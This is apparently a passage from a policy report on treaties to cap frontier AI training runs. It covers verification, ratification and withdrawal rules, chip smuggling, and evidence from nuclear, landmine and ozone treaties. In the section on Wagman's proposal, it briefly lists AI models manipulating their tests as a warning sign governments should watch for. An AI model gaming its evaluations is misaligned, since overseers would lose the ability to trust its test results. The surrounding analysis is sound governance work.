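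Sacks is nearly right about research, since no American inspector could be confident that a Chinese laboratory had stopped working on a better algorithm. His claim is much weaker for the largest training runs. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days, a developer would need 100,000 H100s running together at half their peak speed, in a data centre whose power supply and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images.

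However, satellites can't show what the chips are doing. A government could expel the inspectors from a data centre that had been serving customers and start a forbidden training run the same day. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms agreements for President Ronald Reagan, argued that verification is good enough if it reveals a significant violation in time for the other side to respond. Annual visits would fail that test, because a cheater might finish the run within weeks. Continuous monitoring might pass it, as long as the other governments had already agreed how to respond.

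Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that keeping the agreement is the rational choice. She would have the two countries agree on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of the research by itself, models trying harder to manipulate tests, or a sudden jump in chip use. If these appeared, both countries would slow specified kinds of work. But the first two signs show up inside companies, so the countries would still need evaluators there to report them.

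*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that technical tools could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other, much as verification made nuclear agreements possible. Shih and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries could agree on practical arrangements. Sacks therefore has a point about 2026, but governments could change the situation by funding the tools and testing them at home.

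Existing Chinese rules would help only a little with checking compliance. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. The rules give no independent evaluator continuing access during development. Beijing would know more about its companies than Washington now knows about American ones, but Washington would have to rely on what Beijing reported.

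China has the same doubt about the United States. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media argued that serious talks could begin only after Washington showed that its safety rules worked on its own companies. That demand is fair, and the United States could meet part of it without a treaty by requiring its developers to declare large training runs and letting inspectors test the monitoring methods in American data centres first.

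Negotiators could also choose to limit only what they can check. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections they needed to distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground testing legal. A similar AI treaty would cap the largest training runs and leave most research alone. It would stay useful for less time than the test ban did, because better algorithms would let smaller runs produce the same capabilities.

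## How a treaty starts, changes and ends

The 1963 test ban took effect about two months after its signing, because only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had to ratify it first. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests, has more than 170 ratifications but is still not in force thirty years later, because all 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

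### Who has to ratify first

The TPNW, which bans nuclear weapons, had an easier rule that required 50 ratifications from any states, so it could start without a nuclear-armed party. It reached that number in October 2020, three years after it opened for signature, and took effect the following January.

The NPT could take effect only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states ratified it. It did so in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. Naming a state as a required ratifier ensures that the treaty never operates without it, but also gives that state a veto over the start. The 1996 nuclear test ban names 44 such states, so North Korea alone can keep it from taking effect.

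The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals. This happened less than sixteen months after it was signed. A rule based on shares measures how much of the activity the ratifying states account for, but it can unintentionally give one state the deciding vote. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by developed countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. It ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

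If a treaty has no rule on when it enters into force, it does so under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties once every state that negotiated it has consented. The MIRI draft has no article on entry into force, although it counts several deadlines from that date. If a hundred governments negotiated that text without adding such an article, any one of them could keep the treaty from starting by withholding consent.

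### The rules applied to frontier AI

A treaty that caps training runs could take effect after 50 ratifications from any states, after ratification by both the United States and China, or after ratification by states that host two thirds of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at roughly 5%.

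The Western group below consists of the 27 EU members, the United States, Canada, Britain, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand.

| Who ratifies | Share of AI compute | 50 ratifications | United States and China named | Two thirds of compute | Frontier development covered if the treaty starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty states without frontier developers | 18% at most | Starts | Doesn't start | Doesn't start | Almost none |
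| United States and China alone | About 82% | Doesn't start | Starts | Starts | Nearly all |
| 35 Western states without China | About 77% | Doesn't start | Doesn't start | Starts | American and European developers, but no Chinese ones |

The last column is based on a chart that the writer Poleg made from Epoch AI's database of notable models. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of the frontier models in it.

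The simple count of states gives the worst result, because it would bring into force a treaty that covers almost no developers and block one that covers nearly all of them. The sixty states in the first treaty could still refuse to host large training runs, leaving developers fewer places to rent chips, but no developer would have to change its plans at home.

If a treaty started once states with two thirds of the world's chips had joined, the United States could start it alone. Adding the Montreal Protocol's minimum of eleven states would prevent this, and would also prevent a treaty between the United States and China alone. China has about 10% of the chips, so the treaty would have to require more than 90% to make China's membership necessary. Any group of other states with a tenth of the chips could then block the treaty too.

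The result also depends on how drafters measure shares. China's share is 10% when chips are counted by destination. By ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. By electrical power, China's share is about 11.5%, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, as Europe 2031 explains. Drafters would also need a base date, like the Montreal Protocol's 1986, because shares change over time. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, reports that the American share of new compute rose from 60–63% in 2022–24 to 78% in the first half of 2026.

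Naming the United States and China as required ratifiers is simpler, and it is the only one of the three rules that guarantees the treaty will cover both. But either could then stall it for decades. Drafters can reduce the effect of a delay through provisional application, under which states follow a treaty before it is in force. Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention this way for a month in 2013. The organisation preparing for the 1996 test ban built more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI agency could likewise start registering chips and testing inspection methods while waiting for the last ratification.

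A plan written for middle powers assumes that neither leading country will join at first. Its treaty would take effect once the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Europe, Japan and Canada could together meet the economic condition, but the population condition would probably require India or many states in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

### States that stay out, and firms that go there

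Developers already look abroad for chips they cannot get at home. Moonshot asked at least one European data centre about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips, mainly for running its models but also for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. About three quarters of that rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

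A treaty that assigned each training run to the country where the chips are would miss much of what Chinese developers do. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish where a firm is headquartered from where it operates, and warn that neither link alone gives a government control. In their count, companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. A treaty should put duties on both a developer's home state and its host state, so that the developer escapes only if both stay out of the treaty.

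Chips can also move between countries after they are exported. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data centre had first gone to a customer in Malaysia as a sample (The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026)). Gigabyte said it had the required export permits and a signed promise that the rack would not be resold. One such rack is a large enough cluster to require monitoring under the MIRI draft.

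Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since 2025. In October its customs officers intercepted 30 servers worth about $12 million that a syndicate had labelled as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). But Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If a government that is trying to help loses track of this much trade, far more chips will evade controls through a state that has refused to join.

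The MIRI draft (Scher et al.) includes trade rules that are meant to close these routes. By default, members would approve chip sales to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales of machines for making AI chips would need the council's consent even between members, because a state with its own factory could leave the agreement more easily.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team would add import bans on AI services developed in non-member states. Otherwise, a firm outside the treaty could avoid compliance costs and undercut firms inside it, which would then lobby their governments against joining. The team would also offer non-members incentives to join, such as access to the members' computing clusters for approved uses. Smaller countries would get help with the cost of monitoring, which is high relative to their economies.

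Import bans could lead to disputes under WTO rules, which generally forbid discrimination between members' goods and services. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits never faced a WTO challenge, and the rules contain exceptions for national security. The larger risk is retaliation. Under the middle-power plan, penalties would rise in steps as a country went further with dangerous AI research, starting with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally economic isolation. Members would publish the steps in advance and act together, so no single country took all the retaliation. The United States could still threaten members one at a time with the loss of trade or military protection, and some would probably give way.

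Researchers may also leave for non-member states. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a handful who moved to such a state could help it disproportionately. The draft's research ban would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad. The team also suggests paying for former AI developers to move into safer work, which would make them more expensive for an outside government to hire.

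Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Beijing would object to its joining a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear material. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

A state could gain by joining late. If each member's compute quota depended on its stock of chips when it joined, governments would buy as many chips as they could before joining. Drafters can prevent this by setting one cutoff date for all states, as the NPT did in its definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

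Companies have a similar reason to hurry before a treaty starts. The MIRI draft lets them keep the models they have when it takes effect and train those further with up to 10²³ FLOP. If three years passed between signing and taking effect, as with the TPNW, developers could release several generations of models before the cap applied and keep them all. Protecting only the models that existed at signing would remove most of that incentive.

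### Changing the limits

A compute cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so the parties need a quick way to lower it. Ordinary amendment is slow, and under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. So China could ratify a lower cap while the United States kept the old one.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on its list by a two-thirds vote, which must include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change binds every party six months later, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could use the same division, so that parties could change the compute cap by vote but would have to ratify any new kind of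 limit, such as one on reinforcement learning.

Six months is a long time in AI, and the MIRI draft allows faster changes. The head of its technical body could lower the cap at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could block approval, so a developer that objected to the cut would only have to persuade one of those governments and wait a month for the old cap to return. In the earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website, a majority of a fifteen-member council could have kept the lower cap in place.

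In the United States, Congress would have to instruct a regulator to adopt each new cap, as it would for a treaty council's orders. In 2006, a federal appeals court in Washington held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's parties made after ratification were not enforceable US law.

### Leaving a treaty

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave as the treaty provides, or at any time with the consent of all the other parties. Under Article 56, a party may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could not do so unless every other party agreed.

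Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally. The party must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of its consent, and the change must radically transform what it still has to do. Hungary argued in 1997 that political upheaval and new environmental knowledge released it from a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument and said such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases.

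*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But treaty drafters already discuss that possibility at length, so a government would struggle to claim it was unforeseen. A state worried about being overtaken would therefore need an exit clause.

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, surveyed eight treaties for such clauses, counting the ozone convention and the Montreal Protocol as one.

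| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice a party must give to leave | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then until a party ended it | Two years, with no reason required | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then unlimited from 1995 | Three months, citing extraordinary events | North Korea |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months, citing extraordinary events | United States |
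| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, with extensions of five | Six months, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
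| TPNW (2017) | Unlimited | One year, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice to withdraw, not the six that Finke gives. The United States and others don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal.

None of the eight has a test for when it has done its job and can end. That matters little for a ban on anthrax weapons, which nobody expects to need again. It matters more for an AI treaty, because most of its supporters want development to resume once it is safe. Finke therefore compared seven kinds of condition under which the parties could raise a compute cap. He graded each on how accurately it reflects the risk, how easily the parties could verify it, how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether older treaties offer a good precedent.

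| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the cap stays unless all agree) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that a new organisation will specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |
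| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

The grade for incidents seems too high, because a period without incidents under the cap would be weak evidence of how larger models would behave afterwards. Finke himself warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause incidents.

Progress in readiness is the only condition Finke rates high for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. The parties could ask a council of experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe, though governments might not accept the estimate. They could instead test progress with specific problems, such as explaining a model's outputs completely from its inner workings. He thinks none of these tests would be enough by itself.

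One proposal would impose the cap first and choose the conditions later. The treaty would last five years, and at the start the parties would create an organisation to propose conditions covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

Finke's plan requires agreement to extend the treaty, so a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposal until the treaty ran out. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, and its limits cannot be relaxed without American and Chinese consent. That protects the limits better, but governments must trust that a rival will one day agree to lift them. If the danger is as grave as MIRI believes, MIRI's design is the right one. A government less sure of the danger would probably sign only Finke's version.

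Finke also recommends letting a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. His example is a non-member that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. He would drop the clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

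MIRI's twelve-month notice period is also meant to give the other parties time to disable the leaver's chips. A state that is leaving because it feels threatened seems unlikely to hand them over. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as evidence that withdrawal is hard to deter. They mention stronger measures that their draft omits, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Four months' notice without any of these measures would be dangerous, because a government could spend that time preparing and finish a very large training run within weeks of leaving.

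### Preparing for the last day

The Washington Naval Treaty and the London treaty that extended its ban on new battleships expired at the end of 1936. Britain designed two battleships and ordered materials for them while the ban still applied, then began building them on 1 January 1937.

AI developers could prepare in much the same way. Finke warns that firms confident that a treaty will expire would use the remaining time to prepare for a bigger effort afterwards. A cap on training runs doesn't stop a company from buying chips, signing electricity contracts, collecting data or testing new methods at small scale. It could start a run on the first day after expiry with several years of algorithmic improvements and far more hardware, so the jump in capability might be larger than any before the treaty.

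The MIRI draft would let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that nobody can build up a stockpile. Finke envisages raising the cap in gradual steps, which would make it less useful to prepare for any one date. Parties could also require developers to declare new data centres and large chip orders during the treaty's final two years. This would not stop developers from preparing for the treaty's end, but governments would know the scale of the preparations before deciding on renewal.

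A fixed expiry date also gives lobbyists a deadline, and Finke expects interested groups to concentrate their efforts on the renewal decision. A company with a strong old model that it may legally keep selling would face little competition from newcomers under the cap, so it might support renewal, while a rival with spare chips might campaign against it.

Renewal is easier if the original text provides for it. New START allowed one extension of up to five years, so Joe Biden could agree to it in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, without returning to the Senate. Opponents of an AI treaty might not need to wait for it to expire, because American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did from the ABM Treaty. A developer that wanted out of the cap would then have to persuade only the president. Congress could make withdrawal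 harder by copying its 2023 law barring the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

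## Evidence on whether treaties change behaviour

Rules on ratification and withdrawal matter only if states behave differently once a treaty binds them. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to test whether they do. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier research. Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that his team screened 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. The team then pooled the 82 better studies, which covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Hoffman's colleague Mathieu Poirier. Roughly 250,000 treaties exist, and Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* mistakenly gives that figure as the number analysed.

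### What the pooled studies found

Trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and some seemed to do harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit because breaking them has few consequences.

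These results are discouraging because a frontier AI treaty would probably count as a security treaty. But Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties in the five weak areas may lack rigorous studies. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. A tiny effect in a large data set can therefore score higher than a big effect in a small one. Averages also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, which ended the use of 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org, although environmental treaties as a group showed no effect.

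Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, which is a bad sign for an AI agency that could only inspect data centres and publish reports. The enforcement result probably didn't come from searching the data for patterns, because the team's plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already listed a comparison by enforcement. But the plan also listed several other comparisons, and the more a team makes, the likelier it is that one shows a difference by chance. Governments also don't attach sanctions to treaties at random, and may accept them most readily where they already expect to comply.

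Poirier told Nautilus that treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries did better than those with hundreds of signatories. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiators may weaken a treaty's text as they accommodate more countries. This mildly favours an agreement between the United States and China over a UN convention.

The team also found larger effects when researchers measured them around signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiations may change behaviour through publicity and contact between officials. If so, an AI treaty might do some good before every party has ratified it. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign treaties when they were already changing course for other reasons.

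### States that would have complied anyway

States choose which treaties to join, and they tend to join those they would have complied with anyway. This selection problem makes it hard to tell whether a treaty changes behaviour. If members behave better than non-members, the treaty may have constrained them, or it may only have screened for states that would have behaved well without it.

The NPT is the best-studied example. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sets out the dispute over why. Sceptics say most members never wanted a bomb and the treaty has no enforcement mechanism. Supporters reply that inspections make cheating riskier, and that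 no state has built a bomb while under the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea left before its first test. The treaty's deterrent effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the weapons programmes that governments decided not to start.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that researchers measuring the treaty's effect would ideally rerun history without it or find countries that had joined at random. The actual members include governments that never wanted a bomb, governments that wanted one but joined under pressure, and governments that inherited membership from predecessors with different plans. All of these governments have a reason to say they never wanted a bomb, which makes it hard to tell the groups apart.

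South Korea shows how hard it can be to separate a treaty's influence from an ally's. It was exploring nuclear weapons when it ratified the NPT in 1975, and in early 1976 it cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. But the United States, which had troops in the country, was pressing it to do both.

Of 13 statistical studies that CSIS lists, six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to deal with selection. Using a method called matching, they calculated from each country's circumstances how likely it was to have ratified by a given year, then compared members with non-members that had similar likelihoods. They estimated that a country had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year outside the treaty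 and a 1.14% chance inside it.

That is nearly a sixfold difference, but matching can only balance factors that researchers can measure. The most important factor here is whether a government privately wants a bomb, and governments hide that. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. The number of nuclear programmes is also small, and historians disagree about when some of them started and ended, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result. The figures are good evidence that the treaty had some effect, but much weaker evidence that it cut the risk by five sixths.

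Another approach is to look for a change in the worldwide trend, without comparing members with non-members. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* did this for the 2003 treaty on smoking and found no significant change in the rate at which global cigarette consumption was already falling. Anything else that happened around 2003 can distort this result. The method would work badly for frontier AI, because the industry has only a few years of history and has been growing too fast to give a stable baseline.

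*Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) found that NPT members become more likely to comply as years pass with few violations, and more likely to cheat when they see widespread cheating. Even at the treaty's weakest point, only six members were seeking nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would start with no record of compliance, so an early violation by a leading developer could do lasting damage to compliance.

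### Landmines and the states outside the ban

The Mine Ban Treaty has clearly reduced its members' stocks of mines. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), a yearly report by campaigners for the ban, 94 member states have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. The treaty's effect on the 31 countries outside it is harder to determine. *Authority in the Breach?* describes the negotiators' gamble that a strict treaty without the leading military powers would spread the norm better than a weak one with them.

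Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* argues that the Mine Ban Treaty succeeded, widely changing behaviour among members and also among outsiders, including the United States. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book reports that several non-members partly follow the ban and say they support an eventual complete prohibition. The American record fits this. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the United States used antipersonnel mines only once after the treaty began, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

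But the United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty existed, so the treaty can't have caused that decision, though it may have helped preserve it. American officials were responding to the same campaign and the same photographs of injured civilians that led other governments to sign. Bower closely studied how states behaved but made no statistical comparison. The evidence can therefore show that officials paid attention to the norm, but not how they would have acted without a treaty.

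Landmine Monitor still lists twelve countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty that make antipersonnel mines or reserve the right to. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's government uses more of them than it did two years ago. The norm against mines seems to have held where they had little military value and failed where commanders badly wanted them. The United States and China see great military value in frontier AI, so a treaty restricting it may fail in the same way.

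The withdrawal of five European states from the landmine treaty complicates the selection argument. They gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025), and each withdrawal took six months to take effect. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines once they were out. If the treaty had only selected states that didn't want mines, the states leaving it would have had no reason to withdraw first, so it did constrain them for as long as they chose to stay.

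Rivals also influence one another's decisions to join. Most research looks at each government or armed group separately, according to Peace Science Digest's summary of a study of the mine ban in civil wars. In Sudan, the main southern rebel movement signed a pledge against mines in October 2001, and the government joined the treaty two years later. Studying these decisions separately would miss part of the explanation. An AI treaty would probably depend on a similar exchange, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to sign alone.

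### One treaty with a secret violator, another with an open exit

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and became a party when it took effect in 1975. Around the same time it set up Biopreparat, a civilian front for its biological weapons programme. It expanded the programme for more than a decade, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

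In 1980 the United States publicly voiced suspicions that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention gave it no right to inspect the suspected site at Sverdlovsk. It could have complained to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected in 1989. A study comparing members with non-members in 1985 would probably have recorded the Soviet Union as compliant, so secret violations can make a treaty look effective in the statistics.

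The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so complying required no change of policy. The Soviet Union broke the treaty on an enormous scale. According to Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but they might not have stopped the programme. In 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit some sites, but it never opened its main military laboratories.

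The naval limits of the 1920s worked much better while they lasted. The United States began no new battleship between April 1921 and October 1937. Other governments could see large ships being built, so violations were mostly modest, such as Italian cruisers that exceeded their 10,000-ton limit by more than a thousand tons. The limits broke down because Japan openly left. Its navy had begun designing a far larger ship in 1934, two years before its obligations ended. The *Yamato*, which Japan started building in 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons, against the old limit of 35,000. The United States, Britain and France tried to keep the 35,000-ton limit among themselves but raised it to 45,000 in 1938.

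Large training runs are relatively hard to hide, as battleships were, so a cap on them would probably fail because states withdrew, which would give the other parties some warning. Research on algorithms is easier to conceal, like biological weapons work, and states could violate a ban on it for years before anyone knew.

### Companies under pledges and under law

The most direct evidence about frontier developers comes from the AI pledges of 2023 and 2024, which had no legal force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

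A company that scored zero may have protected its weights without disclosing how, which would be sensible. The study therefore measures openness at least as much as conduct. It also doesn't compare signatories with companies that never signed, so even a high score wouldn't show that the pledge changed a company's behaviour. OpenAI, for example, might have published the same material without signing.

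At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish risk frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. By that spring, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had published one. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave scores between 8% and 35%. Most signatories published a document, which outsiders could check, but did less well on its substance.

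The ozone case offers evidence from companies under binding law. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making the main CFCs by the end of the century, which went further than the Montreal Protocol then required. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of their early cuts voluntarily. The same selection problem applies less to the later, stricter limits, and to developing countries, which had a fund to pay their costs.

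Smaller firms were harder to control. In 2018 the American government scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that worldwide emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen about 25% since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Other researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the increase to eastern China, where insulating-foam manufacturers were using it because it was cheap. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell.

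Scientists caught those firms by detecting the gas in the air, not through the firms' declarations to inspectors. A training run leaves no such trace. A treaty body could watch a dozen frontier developers closely, but cheating might come from less prominent companies whose governments had little reason to check them.

### How far the comparison with older treaties holds

Most of these older treaties concern weapons, and many writers on AI reason from them, especially the nuclear ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. It lists the differences they acknowledge between AI and nuclear weapons, including private industry's dominance in AI, the speed of progress, the fact that AI is software, and the lack of a consensus on its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

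Private ownership mostly makes the older evidence too optimistic, because a government that wants to comply still has to control companies that may resist. CSIS explains that supporters of the NPT also think nuclear power station operators press their governments to comply, because a violation would disrupt their business. Under a compute cap, AI developers would usually have a commercial interest in opposing the treaty. They would have a commercial interest in supporting it only if leaving meant losing chips or customers.

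Governments would also have a stronger commercial motive to cheat on a treaty limiting AI, because renouncing frontier AI would be a much bigger sacrifice than most NPT members made. The 1.14% figure for NPT members is therefore a poor guide to the rate of cheating on an AI treaty, which would probably be higher.

The speed of AI development is a similar problem, because confidence in the NPT grew over decades and an AI treaty might have only a few years to work. But if treaties have their largest effects around signing, the short time matters less than it seems to.

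How hard an AI treaty is to verify depends on what it limits. According to several of the works Hatz reviewed, limits on AI probably can't be verified as reliably as nuclear limits, while Baker thought verification could be made no harder than for nuclear weapons if negotiators focused on chips. However, chips don't emit radiation, and published weights have no nuclear equivalent. The record of earlier treaties is a fair guide for a cap on large training runs, but it is probably too optimistic for a research ban.

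Nearly all frontier developers answer to two governments, the United States and China, which favours an AI treaty because treaties among small groups of states seem to be more effective. The selection problem also matters less to those governments than to a researcher. If both signed because they already wanted to slow down, the treaty would still help each check that the other was doing so.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas. Her sample favours that conclusion, since she left out works that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations about AI. But she is right about warnings, because the Soviet case is relevant to AI if a government wants something a treaty bans and has somewhere to hide it, whereas the NPT's success rate applies only if the two problems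 are alike in many ways.
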